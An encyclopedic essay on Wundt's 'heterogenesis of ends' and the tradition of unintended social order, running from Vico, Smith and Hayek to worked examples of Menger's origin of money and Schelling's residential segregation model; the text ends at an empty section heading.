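# Heterogenesis of ends: how actions produce purposes and outcomes their agents did not intend

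## What the term means

Heterogenesis of ends is the idea that actions have results their agents did not aim at, and that these results can give the agents new aims. Wilhelm Wundt, a German psychologist and philosopher, named it in 1886 in a book on ethics. The phrase has since also been used more loosely for any unintended result, whether or not it changes people's aims.

A visit to an exhibition can illustrate both uses. A woman with no great interest in painting goes to please a friend who has invited her. She stops in front of a small landscape for ten minutes, and by the end of the evening she is asking the gallery owner about the price. Finding a picture she loves was an unintended effect of going. That is enough for the looser use, and catching a cold in the crowd would have been enough too. Wundt's idea also requires the effect to give rise to a new aim. In this case, she now wants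 to buy the landscape, and she may well come back tomorrow without her friend.

### The strict sense and the broad sense

In the strict sense, heterogenesis of ends occurs when an action's unintended effects become new ends or alter the old ones. In the broad sense, it occurs whenever an action or set of actions has an outcome that its agents did not intend, whether or not anyone's ends change.

Wundt defines the term strictly. In *Outlines of Psychology*, which Charles Judd translated into English in 1897, he holds that willed action always has secondary effects outside the first idea of the end, and that these "modify the old ends or add new ones to them". The visitor's wish to buy the landscape is an added end. If she had found her friend miserable, and her plan for a pleasant evening had become a plan to cheer him up, the effect would have modified an old end. The fourth edition of *Ethik*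 (Wundt, 1912) has a fuller version, in which the effects of actions reach beyond their motives and give rise to new motives for future actions, whose effects can begin the process again. Early in the twentieth century, Merz paraphrased both parts of this idea for English readers in *Of the Good*, a chapter of his history of European thought. He wrote that acts of will have effects well beyond their motives and so create "new values", which act back on the individual mind.

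Wundt did not always keep to his own definition. In the chapter *Die sittlichen Motive* ("The moral motives") in the second edition of the *Ethik*, he calls the public benefits of self-interested prudence examples of the heterogenesis of ends. He mentions no change in anyone's motives there, so the term covers only the first half of the process, which is close to the broad sense. A page later he adds the change in motives. An industrialist who exploits a useful invention may at first think only of his own profit, and an official may do his duty only because it pays. Neither can forever ignore the general good that his work does, and that good becomes a contributing motive and eventually, with practice, perhaps even the ruling one.

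Later usage has often kept only the first half. An online encyclopaedia article, *Wilhem Wundt*, glosses the law as "the principle of unintended side-effects", which gives no indication that the law concerns motives. The American sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action, studied what the broad sense covers but used his own term for it, as do most theorists of unintended social order. When Wundt writes of his principle "in its broadest sense", he means that it applies to all mental processes, beyond acts of will, and not the broad sense defined above.

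### The German phrase and its translations

Wundt's phrase is *Heterogonie der Zwecke*. *Zweck* is the ordinary German word for an end or purpose. *Heterogonie* joins the Greek for "other" to a root that means begetting or offspring. In this image, an end that a person now pursues is the offspring of actions she took for a different purpose.

Wundt's term has no standard English translation. Judd chose "heterogony of ends"; others have written "heterogeneity" or "heterogenesis", and "goals" or "purposes" in place of "ends". "Heterogeneity" is the weakest of these because it means only that things differ in kind, whereas Wundt's claim is about where ends come from. "Heterogenesis" keeps the idea of origin and is easier for English readers than "heterogony".

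"Heterogenesis of ends" is also the closest to the Italian, *eterogenesi dei fini*. Luigi Agliardi published an Italian translation of Wundt's *Outlines*, *Compendio di psicologia*, in Turin in 1900. The Italian phrase has since spread well beyond psychology, and the broad sense has become common largely through Italian. Commentators on politics and law use it when a reform turns out differently from what its sponsors planned, and most readily when it has the opposite effect. An unintended effect that works against the aim of the action that caused it is called a perverse effect. For example, a rent ceiling might leave tenants with fewer flats to choose from. Perverse effects make good news stories, which may be why the Italian phrase often has an ironic tone that Wundt's lacks. Most of his own examples are of selfish beginnings that lead to public-spirited ends.

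### End, motive, means and side effect

An end is the result that an agent has in mind and aims at, and a motive is what moves her to aim at it. The same end can go with different motives. The visitor's end was to please her friend, and her motive may have been affection, or guilt at having turned down his last two invitations.

Wundt ties motive and end more closely together than this. In *Die sittlichen Motive*, he holds that when a person deliberates, the idea of an end is itself the motive, but it can move the will only through the feeling bound up with it. Because he regards a result that someone pictures and cares about as both motive and end, he tends to write that an effect has turned into a "motive" where a modern reader might expect "end".

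Means are whatever the agent does or uses to reach the end, such as the tram ride to the gallery. A side effect is an effect of the action that is neither the end nor a means to it, such as the visitor's lost hour of sleep. These labels describe how a result relates to an agent's plans at a given time, so a result's label can change. The public benefit of the industrialist's invention begins as a side effect of his pursuit of profit, but it becomes an end once he works for the sake of it.

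The gallery case differs slightly from the industrialist's. Seeing the landscape was the side effect and owning it is the new end, so the effect prompted an end rather than becoming one. Wundt's formula covers both cases, since it requires only that unintended parts of the result become motives, or elements of motives, from which new ends arise. But the two cases need different evidence. To show that the industrialist's motives have changed, one has to show that he now cares about something he was already causing. For the visitor, one has to show that she would not have wanted the picture if she had seen it in a shop window on another day.

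### Intended and anticipated

"Unintended" and "unanticipated" have different meanings, though people often treat them as synonyms. An effect is unintended if the agent did not aim at it, and unanticipated if she did not expect it. An effect can be either one alone, both, or neither, and the evening at the gallery can supply an example of each of these four combinations.

| | Anticipated | Not anticipated |
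|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | Her friend is pleased that she came. | She buys a raffle ticket at the door in the hope of the main prize, with no expectation of winning, and wins. |
| **Not intended** | She is tired at work the next morning, as she knew she would be. | She comes upon a landscape that she longs to own. |

One can dispute whether any consequence belongs in the top right-hand cell, as both intended and unanticipated. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) leave no room for such a case in their diagram of the terminology in *That's important, but*, an interview study of computer scientists. On their reading of Merton's term, unanticipated consequences are always unintended, while unintended consequences may be anticipated or not. A good argument for this is that aiming at a result requires having it in mind, which is in some sense anticipating it.

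The raffle ticket shows that whether a result can be intended but unanticipated depends on what "anticipated" means. The visitor had the prize in mind and acted to get it, so she intended to win, though she thought it very unlikely. If "anticipated" means "thought of", the cell for intended but unanticipated results is empty. If it means "expected", the cell contains every result that someone sought and achieved but had thought unlikely. The second meaning is used here because "unawareness" already describes not having a possibility in mind at all. Under either meaning, nobody can intend a result of which she is wholly unaware.

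Two other candidates for the cell are less convincing. In the first, an intended result arrives by an unexpected route, as when the friend is pleased, but only because the visitor's interest in the landscape led the gallery owner to come over and talk to them both. She wanted and expected that result, and failed to anticipate only the route. In the second, a vague intention is fulfilled in a form that nobody foresaw, as when someone sets out "to have an interesting evening" and has one. The evening is interesting, as she expected, and only the details surprise her.

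The bottom row matters more for the rest of the subject, because heterogenesis of ends in either sense begins there, and it can begin in either cell. A person who moves abroad for a better salary knows that she will have to learn the language and regards this as a nuisance, but ten years later she is translating its poets for pleasure. Learning the language was an effect she anticipated but did not intend, and it became an end. Wundt's wording in the *Outlines* is ambiguous on this point. He describes the secondary effects as "not thought of in the first ideas of end", which could mean that the agent had not thought of them at all, or only that they were not part of her aim. The *Ethik* supports the weaker reading, since it requires only that the effect and the idea of the end do not coincide.

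Keeping the cells of the bottom row apart also matters in practice, because "unintended" sounds like an excuse. Do and colleagues report an argument by Parvin and Pollock that loose use of the term lets people disown consequences they could have foreseen. If a company sells a product knowing that it will make some users sleep less, the company anticipates the lost sleep even though it doesn't intend it.

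### One act, many acts and a changing purpose

Talk of unintended results runs together three things that call for different explanations.

One case is a single person's act with a side effect. The visitor buys the landscape and disappoints another guest who had hoped to buy it. Knowing her aim is enough to establish that she did not intend the disappointment, and her act and its circumstances are enough to explain it.

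Many people's acts can also combine to produce a result that none of them intended. Suppose thirty people each buy a picture by the same painter because they like it, and the price of the painter's work doubles. None of them aimed to raise the price, and no single purchase would have caused the rise. Each buyer may still have got exactly what they wanted. To explain the rise, one has to show how the separate purchases add up, which one cannot learn from any single buyer's plans, even with complete knowledge of them.

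A change of purpose during its pursuit is a separate case, which involves comparing the same person at two times. At eight o'clock the visitor wanted to please her friend, and by ten she wanted a landscape. Such a change need not come from an unintended effect. People also revise their ends because somebody argued them out of the old ones, or because they grew older. The change counts as heterogenesis of ends in the strict sense only if an unintended effect of the person's own action, or of actions in which she took part, caused it.

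The broad sense covers both the disappointed guest and the doubled price. Neither is yet a case in the strict sense, although either can lead to one. When the painter's prices have doubled, some people will begin to buy the pictures to resell them. A joint result that nobody intended has then given individuals a new end, and their purchases will move the price further. Wundt was interested in long sequences of this kind in custom and religion. Evidence about markets or traffic, however good, therefore cannot by itself confirm his law, because it may show that nobody planned the outcome without showing whether anyone came to want something new.

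### Learning systems, and four questions

Part of the current debate is about machines and requires two more terms. A learning system is a computer program with a large set of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. An automatic procedure changes these numbers over many trials or examples to improve the system's score, so the designers do not write out the behaviour rule by rule. The score is called the training objective, and it is a proxy for what the designers want, which they can seldom write down exactly. These definitions leave open the disputed question of whether such a system has ends at all, in the sense of results that it represents and aims at.

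The views described in later sections differ on four questions. The oldest is whether acting changes what people want, as the strict sense requires, or mostly reveals wants they already had and changes their opinion of how to satisfy them. The parallel question for learning machines is whether a system can acquire an end that nobody gave it, and how an observer could distinguish such an end from a badly chosen training objective that the system is correctly optimizing. The third is whether designers could anticipate most unintended effects if they had the time and incentive to look for them, or whether many of these effects are beyond anything a designer could have had in mind. The last is who is responsible for a result that nobody intended, especially when many people, or a machine, came between the first decision and the harm.

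## Wundt's law: the effects of an action supply new purposes

Before he wrote on ethics, Wundt trained as a doctor, assisted the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, and in 1879 founded the first laboratory devoted to psychology, at Leipzig. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his great ambition was to build a single system of knowledge, practice and politics. That ambition may be why he based a claim about morals on general laws of the mind, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing those laws.

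### Creative synthesis and relations

Wundt's law of resultants, as presented in the *Outlines*, holds that a mental compound has attributes that are not the sum of the attributes of its parts. In his simplest example, several tones sounded together have a character, and arouse a feeling, that nobody would arrive at by adding up the tones heard singly. Similarly, sensations contribute to the arrangement of things in space, but that arrangement is not a property of any one sensation. The law is clearest in a work of art or a train of reasoning, where the whole is a new mental content that the elements made possible but did not contain. Wundt called this principle creative synthesis. He did not think it mysterious, because he accepted that the new attributes can be understood from the elements once the elements are present.

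Some people thought the word "creative" contradicted the conservation of energy, the physical law that energy can change form but its total stays the same. Wundt replied that physics measures masses, forces and energies, whereas psychology measures "subjective values and ends". A man uses about the same energy to sign a cheque for a hospital as to sign one for a bribe, and no physical law determines what either signature is worth to him or what he means to achieve by it. So the value of a mental whole can exceed that of its parts, and its purpose can be "different and higher", without any change in the energy involved.

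The law of relations complements this. Every mental content gets its significance from its relations to other contents, so its significance can change even if the content doesn't. A remark that is a joke between friends may be an insult from a stranger.

### The law step by step

In the next part of the *Outlines*, Wundt derives the heterogenesis of ends from these two laws. Suppose a man rents an allotment because vegetables have become expensive. His end is cheap vegetables, and he regards the rent, the spade and his Saturday mornings as means to it. His action then has effects that his first idea of the end did not include. The woman on the next plot gives him seedlings and stays to talk, and he discovers that he is good at pruning.

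Some of these effects matter to him and become new motives, which may alter his old end or add another. He may still grow vegetables, but now choose odd varieties of bean because his neighbour likes to swap them. Or he may take on a new end and stand for the allotment committee. Once he is on the committee, his actions will have effects he did not picture when he stood for it, and the process starts again.

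Both laws apply here. The pleasure of a Saturday morning on the plot is a resultant of exercise, company and open air, none of which would have produced it alone. That pleasure then changes the relations among the things that were there before. He used to put up with the mornings to get vegetables, and now the vegetables may be little more than his reason for going. Wundt describes this in general terms as new contents entering into relation with the old components, which changes how the old components relate to each other and therefore what they produce next.

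In the second step, Wundt writes, secondary effects "always arise". He explains in the *Ethik* that other influences always act alongside an action, so the effect of a choice does not generally match the idea that prompted it. On this view, better planning could reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it.

### Growth and opposites

Heterogenesis of ends is one of three laws of development in the *Outlines*, each of which applies a shorter-range law to longer stretches of mental life. The law of mental growth extends the law of resultants. If single combinations produce something more than their parts, then a long series of them should make a mind richer, and Wundt thinks this happens in the normal development of people and communities. He adds that growth requires continuous mental processes, which many circumstances can interrupt, and that mental values can also disappear.

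The law of development towards opposites extends a law of contrast, under which feelings come in opposed pairs, such as pleasure and displeasure or excitement and depression, and each gains intensity from its opposite. A feeling that is weak at first grows by contrast with the predominant one until it takes over, and the reverse process can then begin. Wundt finds this pattern in the ages of life. The excitable, superficial temperament of childhood gives way to the slower and sometimes melancholy temperament of youth, then to the decisiveness of maturity and the contemplative quiet of old age. He finds it even more in history, where one intellectual tendency displaces another.

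The laws also work together. If a society only alternated between opposites, it would return to where it started, but growth and the heterogenesis of ends prevent this. For instance, a generation may return to its grandparents' taste for plain furniture, but it will have its own reasons and will probably buy different pieces.

Wundt did not rank the law consistently. Elsewhere he lists the heterogenesis of ends as a basic principle of mental life alongside resultants, relations and contrasts, rather than deriving it from them. This is a small example of why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his work as "riven by tensions and ambiguities". The inconsistency makes little difference to how the law works, but it leaves open how much of the law would still hold if creative synthesis turned out to be mistaken.

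### The law in the *Ethik*

The *Ethik* had a second edition in 1892 and an English translation in 1897. The law appears on page 266 of the second edition, at the end of a long survey of religion, custom, property, tools and trade. Wundt introduces it as the name for a "general experience", so he is summarizing the facts he has surveyed, not deducing the law from his psychology. He describes both the cycle of effects and new motives and the whole chain of ends that results.

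Wundt argues that the motives at the start of such a chain need not have included any idea of its final end, nor been able to produce the last motives by themselves. The first motives lead to the last through the effects, particularly the parts of each effect that lay outside the motive. The distance between the first motive and the last end depends on the length of the chain and on whether motives change gradually or suddenly.

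Some critics took Wundt to be claiming that motives have no inner relation to the ends that arise from them. He dismisses this in a footnote as a plain misreading, and the allotment example shows why. The man wanted vegetables and got them, and each change in his ends makes sense given what had just happened to him. His ends seem unconnected only if one compares his initial concern with the price of carrots to the later committee election.

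In the *Outlines*, Wundt argues briefly that the law matters most for ethics because ideas of ends, and the feelings attached to them, are most important in acts of will. The *Ethik* has a fuller argument. Wundt believed that moral life everywhere grows from two basic kinds of feeling, reverence for superhuman powers and affection for other people. He needed to explain how these two could lead to so many moral outlooks, and a process in which every action can supply new motives would explain this. Vico, the eighteenth-century Neapolitan philosopher, had already described institutions that grew out of narrower aims, but Wundt was looking for the psychological mechanism.

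Wundt also thought the law exposed the common mistake of assuming that a practice began because of its present use or people's present motives for keeping it up. If traders today keep their promises because business depends on trust, it does not follow that anyone invented promising for the sake of business. He blamed neglect of the law for many failed ethical theories.

The law also applies to the future. Because each stage of moral life prepares the next without containing it, nobody can assume that later morality will stay within what now seems conceivable. Wundt claims to foresee at most the general outline of what comes next.

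Wundt also proposes a law of three stages. Moral ideas start out much alike everywhere, diverge as religions and societies diverge, and finally converge on a humane morality under the influence of religion and philosophy. Unlike the heterogenesis of ends, this law predicts the direction in which morality develops, and the evidence for it is weaker. The heterogenesis of ends could hold even if the three stages were wrong. Wundt supports the stages with sweeping comparisons between peoples. He maintains, for instance, that morality remained most stunted where people could live without effort on what nature provided, as on many Pacific islands, but he cites no observations to support this.

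### Wundt's examples

People most easily mistake a present use for an original purpose when they explain customs. Wundt thought that many customs grew out of religious ceremony and that people credited them with useful purposes only later. His account of animal slaughter shows how this could happen. He supposes that early people felt that killing an animal violated the natural order. Sacrifice probably helped them overcome their reluctance, because an act forbidden for one's own purposes was pleasing to a god, and once people had consecrated the animal, they could eat it too. Ordinary slaughter for food kept its religious ceremonies long afterwards, in some places up to Wundt's day.

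Such a ceremony may keep meat clean or a slaughterhouse orderly, and butchers may continue it for those reasons. Wundt argues that neither fact is evidence of how it started or what its founders wanted. His own account of its origin is conjecture, as he acknowledges with the word "probably". He had no record of the first sacrifice and was reasoning back from later practice and myth.

Abstention from meat grew from the same reluctance but developed differently. The Pythagoreans recommended it, as did the Neoplatonists centuries later. On page 244 of the second edition, Wundt traces the practice to reverence for nature and for fellow creatures. But people who give up meat out of reverence also deny themselves something, as ascetics do for quite different reasons. Because the effects coincided, he argues, the motives came to coincide as well. The nature-worshipper eventually abstained for the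 bliss he hoped to gain rather than for the animals' sake.

This is the purest of Wundt's examples because the outward act stays the same while one of its side effects replaces the original motive. It also reverses the usual direction of change in his examples, since a concern for other creatures turns into a concern for oneself. The evidence is incomplete, however, because Wundt names schools of thought rather than individuals whose motives changed. If early members abstained out of reverence and later members joined in search of bliss, the school's motives changed, though perhaps no individual's did. That would still fit a law about communities, but it would not show that acting on one motive gives a person another.

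The industrialist and the official each change within their own lifetime, beginning by serving themselves and coming to care about the public good they do. In the same chapter of the *Ethik*, Wundt describes how such a motive might become established. With practice, a consideration that at first needs deliberation can become an immediate impulse. A person of mature character keeps a promise or tells the truth without working out why, because many past reasons have merged into a single readiness to act.

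He thinks sympathy is as original in human beings as self-regard, so he does not derive all concern for others from self-interest. The public benefits that self-interest produces can support public spirit or maintain an existing balance, but only if public spirit also has sources of its own. In his view, a society would collapse if its officials and traders did only the minimum that self-interest required. He points to historical periods of general moral decay, and adds that a pure egoist has no reason to worry about the generations who will live with the result. The industrialist therefore already has some capacity to care about the public benefits of his work, and only has to notice them.

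Wundt's most modern example is transport, where he writes that the means first created the end. When inventors first timidly tried the new means of transport, people's ideas of what these could do were limited by earlier experience. New purposes came later, and people usually willed each one consciously only shortly before they achieved it. Trade could now relieve local shortages, and local or provincial labour markets became national and in part international. International arbitration, which people had mocked as a utopian dream a century earlier, had taken place more than once, and Wundt credits this to pressure from commercial interests.

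This example is easier to check than sacrifice and abstention, because the change happened within living memory and others could compare Wundt's account with what people had written about the first railways. Wundt does not make this comparison himself. He also expected that growing traffic between nations would strengthen the guarantees against war, and he published that expectation in 1892, twenty-two years before the First World War. His own law should perhaps have made him more cautious. He is more cautious elsewhere in the chapter, where he observes that advancing culture creates new crimes, such as forms of fraud and forgery, as readily as new virtues. He writes that draught animals once lightened the slave's burden, but that machines now threaten to make slaves of people who own nothing.

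### Objections and replies

Wundt's law seems to understate the role of reason in moral life. People can also acquire new ends without discovering them in the effects of their own actions. Someone who has never owned a slave or profited from one may turn against slavery after reading a pamphlet.

The second edition of the *Ethik* supports a partial reply to this objection. Wundt recognizes motives of reason, which arise from the idea of an ideal human destiny. He credits philosophy with a share in the growth of humane morality, and he writes that slavery and serfdom gave way above all to the command of moral duty. But in the same edition he treats right action without deliberation as the chief mark of moral maturity, and remarks that later reflection often spoils a sound impulse. He never explains how argument and the effects of action combine to change people's ends. The objection therefore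 counts against the law as a complete account of moral change, but not as an account of one source of it.

One can also object that the law does not explain the changes it describes. Suppose two industrialists' inventions do equal good, and one man comes to care about that good while the other cares only about his profits. Calling the first man's change heterogenesis does not explain why the two men differ. Wundt does mention causes that might explain it, such as attention to the results, long practice and a sympathy already present. But then these causes explain the change, and "heterogenesis of ends" names the pattern they produce.

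The German sociologist Max Weber made a deeper criticism, directed at creative synthesis, in his studies of the economists Wilhelm Roscher and Karl Knies. The studies first appeared between 1903 and 1906 and are included in *Gesammelte Aufsätze zur Wissenschaftslehre*, his collected essays on the theory of science. Weber held that the "new" element in such a synthesis lies in our valuation. For example, a river in flood leaves silt on a plain. Farmers who arrive later see the fertile land as new and precious, but the novelty lies in what the silt is worth to them, and a geologist can describe the whole process without mentioning that value. Likewise, a historian who finds that a higher idea of justice emerged from clan feuds may be reporting a sequence of events together with his own approval of where it led.

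Wundt had already conceded part of this by saying that psychological measurement deals with subjective values. The concession weakens his law of mental growth, because if mental life "grows" only by somebody's standard of value, psychology cannot discover that growth in the way it discovers how people perceive tones. His confidence that morality advances is open to the same criticism.

The heterogenesis of ends is less vulnerable to Weber's argument, because the valuation that matters there is the agent's own. A historian can determine whether the man on the allotment now wants to sit on the committee without thinking that committees are a good thing, just as one can report that a miser has come to love money without approving. Weber's argument rules out calling the new end higher than the old one as a matter of science, but a historian can still say that the end is new to the person who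 has it. The law also does not depend on the stronger parts of creative synthesis. It requires only that effects can differ from the ideas that prompted them and can come to matter to the agent.

Wundt's law may not explain anything, because it gives no way to predict which new end will arise. It fits the man's joining the committee, but it would also fit his giving up the allotment because of the slugs. Even if he had grown cheap vegetables for thirty years and wanted nothing else, Wundt could have replied that the new motives were still to come.

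Whether the law is true depends on how strongly one reads it. Actions always have some effect outside their agent's idea of the end, but this is close to trivial, since every footstep wears the pavement. The stronger claim that such effects always produce new ends is almost certainly false, because people ignore most of what they cause. In the *Ethik*, Wundt's general formula states without qualification that new motives arise, but when he explains the mechanism he writes only that the unintended parts of an effect "can" become motives. Only this weaker version is defensible, and no single case could refute it.

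Even so, the law has some use in explanation. It shows that a historian cannot infer the origin of a practice from its present purpose, and it directs anyone studying a change of motive to the effects of the person's earlier actions. To explain why one effect becomes an end and another does not, the law would have to specify how often the effect must recur, how visible it must be, and what the person must already care about. Wundt mentions practice, attention and sympathy but measures none of them, though he had built his reputation on measuring sensations. He left experiments on how motives change to later psychologists.

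## The view that unintended results form an order

Wundt's law describes how a person's actions change that person's own ends. An older tradition holds that people who pursue private aims unintentionally build institutions that serve wider ones, which can happen without anyone's ends changing. Some in this tradition think that a purpose higher than any human one guides history, while others think that people's separate actions, and the ways these affect each other, are enough to explain the institutions.

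### Providence and the cunning of reason

Vico argues in *The New Science* (third edition, 1744) that self-love rules people, so each man mainly wants his own advantage. A man living alone wants only his own safety. When he has a wife and children, he wants their safety too. His concern widens as he joins a city, rules other peoples and trades with foreign nations, until it includes all humankind, but at every stage he still loves his own advantage most. Vico concludes that only divine providence could keep him within the bounds of family, city and human society.

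The book's conclusion lists cases in which people aimed at one thing and produced another. Men meant to satisfy their lust and abandon their offspring, but founded marriage and the family. Nobles meant to abuse their power over the common people, but ended up subject to laws that made the people free. Vico believed these narrow ends served a wider one, the preservation of the human race, and that even ruin could serve it. If the citizens of a corrupt republic thought only of their private interests, and neither a monarch nor a conqueror restored order, he expected civil wars to turn their cities back into forests. The few survivors, reduced to bare necessities, would then become sociable and honest again.

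Vico thought that chance could not explain this order, because the same conduct always leads to the same results. He also challenged his readers to think of other causes that would have preserved human society better, expecting them to fail. Neither argument establishes that a mind directs events. Regular results can arise without a plan, as when walkers who prefer short routes wear footpaths across the corners of lawns in every city. Readers may fail to think of better causes only because their imagination is limited. A providence that works through both prosperity and collapse is also compatible with any course history might take.

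Santori's *The Latin Invisible Hand* reports that one of Vico's axioms has interested economists, who know it mainly through Albert Hirschman's 1977 work. The axiom holds that legislation turns three vices (ferocity, avarice and ambition) into armies, commerce and government, and so produces civil happiness. Vico took this as proof of providence. But lawmakers bring about this change, presumably knowingly, so the example is closer to ordinary design than the ones in his conclusion.

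In his lectures on history, published posthumously in 1837, the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel held instead that reason guides history. He saw history as the growth of the consciousness of freedom, which reason brings about through individuals' passions, while those passions bear the losses. He called this the cunning of reason. Julius Caesar fought his rivals to protect his own position, and his victory gave Rome the single ruler that, in Hegel's view, its history by then required. Hegel compared the process to building a house, in which builders use fire to melt the iron and wind to fan the fire, and the finished house keeps out both. In the same way, people's passions produce a social order that restrains those passions.

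Hegel's comparison of history to the building of a house fails on the point he most needs, which is that history has an architect as a house does. His evidence for one is mainly the direction he finds in history, so a reader who doubts that direction has little reason to accept the architect.

### Explanations without a guide

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch doctor who settled in London, published a poem in 1705 about a rich hive of vain and dishonest bees, and reissued it with a commentary in 1714 as *The Fable of the Bees*. Lawyers in the hive make their living from quarrels, and smiths from the demand for locks. When Jove makes every bee honest, these trades collapse, along with the trade in luxuries, and the remaining bees move to a hollow tree. Mandeville was right that extravagant spending pays other people's wages, but he overstated the connection, because a hive without thieves could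 spend its lock money on things it would rather have. He also wrote later that it takes a skilful politician to turn private vices into public benefits, so his account still relies on a designer.

Adam Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" in two books. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a greedy landlord can eat no more than a peasant can, so he spends the rest of his harvest on people who supply him with luxuries, and thereby feeds them. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), a merchant invests at home because he can watch his money more closely there, and so supports his country's industry without intending to. Scholars still argue over whether the hand is God's. *History without providence* concludes that Smith's works offer sound arguments for both a theological reading and a secular one.

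The answer matters for understanding Smith, but much less for his explanations. The landlord's small stomach and taste for luxuries explain why other people eat, even if God plays no part. Hegel's account of Caesar, however, needs reason to explain why an ambitious general and a civil war should have produced the outcome history needed.

Smith's contemporary Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, wrote that nations "stumble upon establishments" that result from human action but not from any human design. Ferguson argued that people try to remove an inconvenience or gain some immediate advantage, and arrive at ends they had not imagined. He was mainly attacking the belief that wise founders had planned the constitutions of ancient states. *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order* points out the apparent paradox that Ferguson's sentence about stumbling upon establishments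 cites the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, a French politician who spent years conspiring.

The economist Friedrich Hayek took Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay in 1967. He thought the usual division of things into natural and artificial left no place for what he called spontaneous orders, such as languages, markets and customary law, which people make but nobody designs. He had argued in 1945 that prices let people adjust to facts they do not know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers far away use less tin without having heard of the mine. No planner could collect all the local knowledge behind such adjustments. Unlike Vico, Hayek had a specific reason to think an unplanned order might do better than a planned one.

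### What an invisible-hand explanation must contain

An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern can arise from the separate actions of people who did not intend it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used the term in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for explanations of things that look designed. His main example was the state. He argued that people who bought protection from competing agencies could create a minimal state without intending to.

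Edna Ullmann-Margalit examined this form of explanation in *Invisible-hand explanations* (1978). The pattern to be explained must be structured enough to suggest a planner. The explanation must describe what individuals wanted and did, with none of them aiming at the pattern, and show how their actions led to it through ordinary events rather than a string of lucky accidents. Saying only that an institution "emerged" does not explain it, because that leaves out the process.

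Ullmann-Margalit also distinguished aggregate explanations, which show how separate acts add up to a pattern, from functional-evolutionary ones, which explain why a pattern persists by what it does for the society that has it. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, argued that no single form of explanation could do everything she expected of the aggregate kind. He instead separated genetic explanations, which concern how a pattern actually came about, from "systematic-dispositional" ones, which concern what a system of such people tends to produce. The division is useful because a plausible process may not be the one that happened.

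### How money could begin without a plan

The Austrian economist Carl Menger asked why people hand over useful goods for small metal discs that seem to have no use. Philosophers since Plato had answered that metal became money by law or general agreement. In his 1892 article *On the Origins of Money*, Menger replied that people would have remembered such an important decision, especially as it must have happened in many places, but no reliable record mentions one.

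Menger's own explanation begins with the difficulty of barter. If A wants something B has, B wants something C has, and C wants something A has, all three could gain from an exchange, but no two of them can agree on a trade. People can get around this because goods differ in what Menger calls saleableness, or how easily an owner can sell them at any time at a normal price. A person can sell corn on any market day for nearly what he paid, but if he has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts today, he will probably lose a good deal.

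Suppose a man brings a telescope to market to trade for shoes. He talks to ten traders each market day. One trader in a hundred wants a telescope, and one in ten has shoes to spare. Half have salt to spare, and half would accept salt in exchange. For simplicity, assume these facts are independent and ignore prices.

1. To barter directly, he needs a trader who has shoes and also wants a telescope. Only one trader in 1,000 fits, so he will wait 100 market days on average.
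2. To get salt, he needs a trader who has salt and wants a telescope. One in 200 fits, which means 20 market days.
3. To turn the salt into shoes, he needs a trader who has shoes and accepts salt. One in 20 fits, which means two more market days.

Taking the salt reduces his expected wait from 100 market days to 22, even though he has no use for it.

Menger thinks only the shrewdest traders do this at first. They benefit as long as enough people want salt, even if no one regards it as money. Others see them succeed and copy them, and copying becomes a habit. Each person who starts to accept salt makes it easier to pass on, so the next person has a stronger reason to accept it. If nine traders in ten have salt to spare and nine in ten accept it, the telescope owner's wait falls to about 12 market days. Eventually, people stop thinking of salt as an especially saleable good and divide everything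 into money and wares.

In most places gold and silver, rather than other goods, became money because many people wanted them and because they are scarce, durable, easy to divide and cheap to transport relative to their value. States later standardized coins and decided which metals debtors could pay in. Menger calls money the "unpremeditated resultant" of individual efforts and holds that the state improved it but did not create it.

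Money is the most favourable case for the tradition, since almost everyone gains from having it and each step towards it benefits the person who takes it. Even so, Menger notes that once money is in use, people who bring other goods to market are at a disadvantage. A man whose creditors force him to sell a stock of surgical instruments must take whatever price he can get, while a man with cash can usually buy at the normal price.

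In Curren's terms, Menger explains well what bartering traders would tend to do, but his account is doubtful as a history of what people actually did. He stresses that there is no record of a founding decision, but he has no record of the gradual process either. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that nobody had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone seen money develop from one.

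### How two mixed streets could separate without a plan

The American economist Thomas Schelling used the same form of explanation for a less welcome result, residential segregation. In his models, published in 1969 and 1971, people of two groups move house when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. In one version, people differ in how small a minority they are willing to be part of. A simplified example of this version can be worked by hand.

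North Street and South Street have ten houses each. Five blue households and five yellow households live on each street, and all twenty like an even mixture best. Each household also requires a minimum number of households of its own colour on its street, counting itself. In each group of five, the minimums are one, two, three, four and five. A household whose minimum is not met exchanges houses with a dissatisfied household of the other colour on the other street. At the start, every household has five of its own colour on its street, so nobody wants to move.

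Then the most tolerant blue household on North Street and the most tolerant yellow household on South Street swap houses to shorten both families' commutes.

| Exchange | Why a blue household leaves North Street | Blue households left there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter journey to work | 4 |
| 2 | Requires 5, counts 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Requires 4, counts 3 | 2 |
| 4 | Requires 3, counts 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Requires 2, counts 1 | 0 |

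The yellow households leave South Street in the same order and for the same reasons. After five exchanges, North Street is entirely yellow and South Street entirely blue. The average household would have been content with three houses of its own colour out of ten, and every household would have preferred five. No household can restore the mixture by moving back alone.

The result also depends on who moves first. If the two least tolerant households had swapped houses to shorten their journeys to work, the four blue households left on North Street would all have accepted a count of four, and nobody else would have moved. The streets separate completely only when the most tolerant households move first, because the neighbours they leave behind are harder to satisfy.

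The example shows that neither a law nor deep hostility is needed to produce the two streets, though a visitor might suspect one or the other. It does not show that these causes were absent from any real city. In the United States, local laws, restrictive clauses in property deeds and lenders' rules deliberately kept groups apart, and Schelling's models leave out such causes.

Menger's traders and Schelling's households each act on their own preferences, get what they wanted at that step, and contribute to a pattern they did not aim at. The two outcomes differ in value because of how each step affects other people. A trader who starts to accept salt makes salt more useful to everyone else, whereas a blue household that leaves North Street makes the street less acceptable to the blue households still there. The mechanism ensures only that each step suited the person who took it, given what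 others had done so far. The result may still be one that nobody likes, and a planner might or might not have done better.

### Does the benefit explain the institution?

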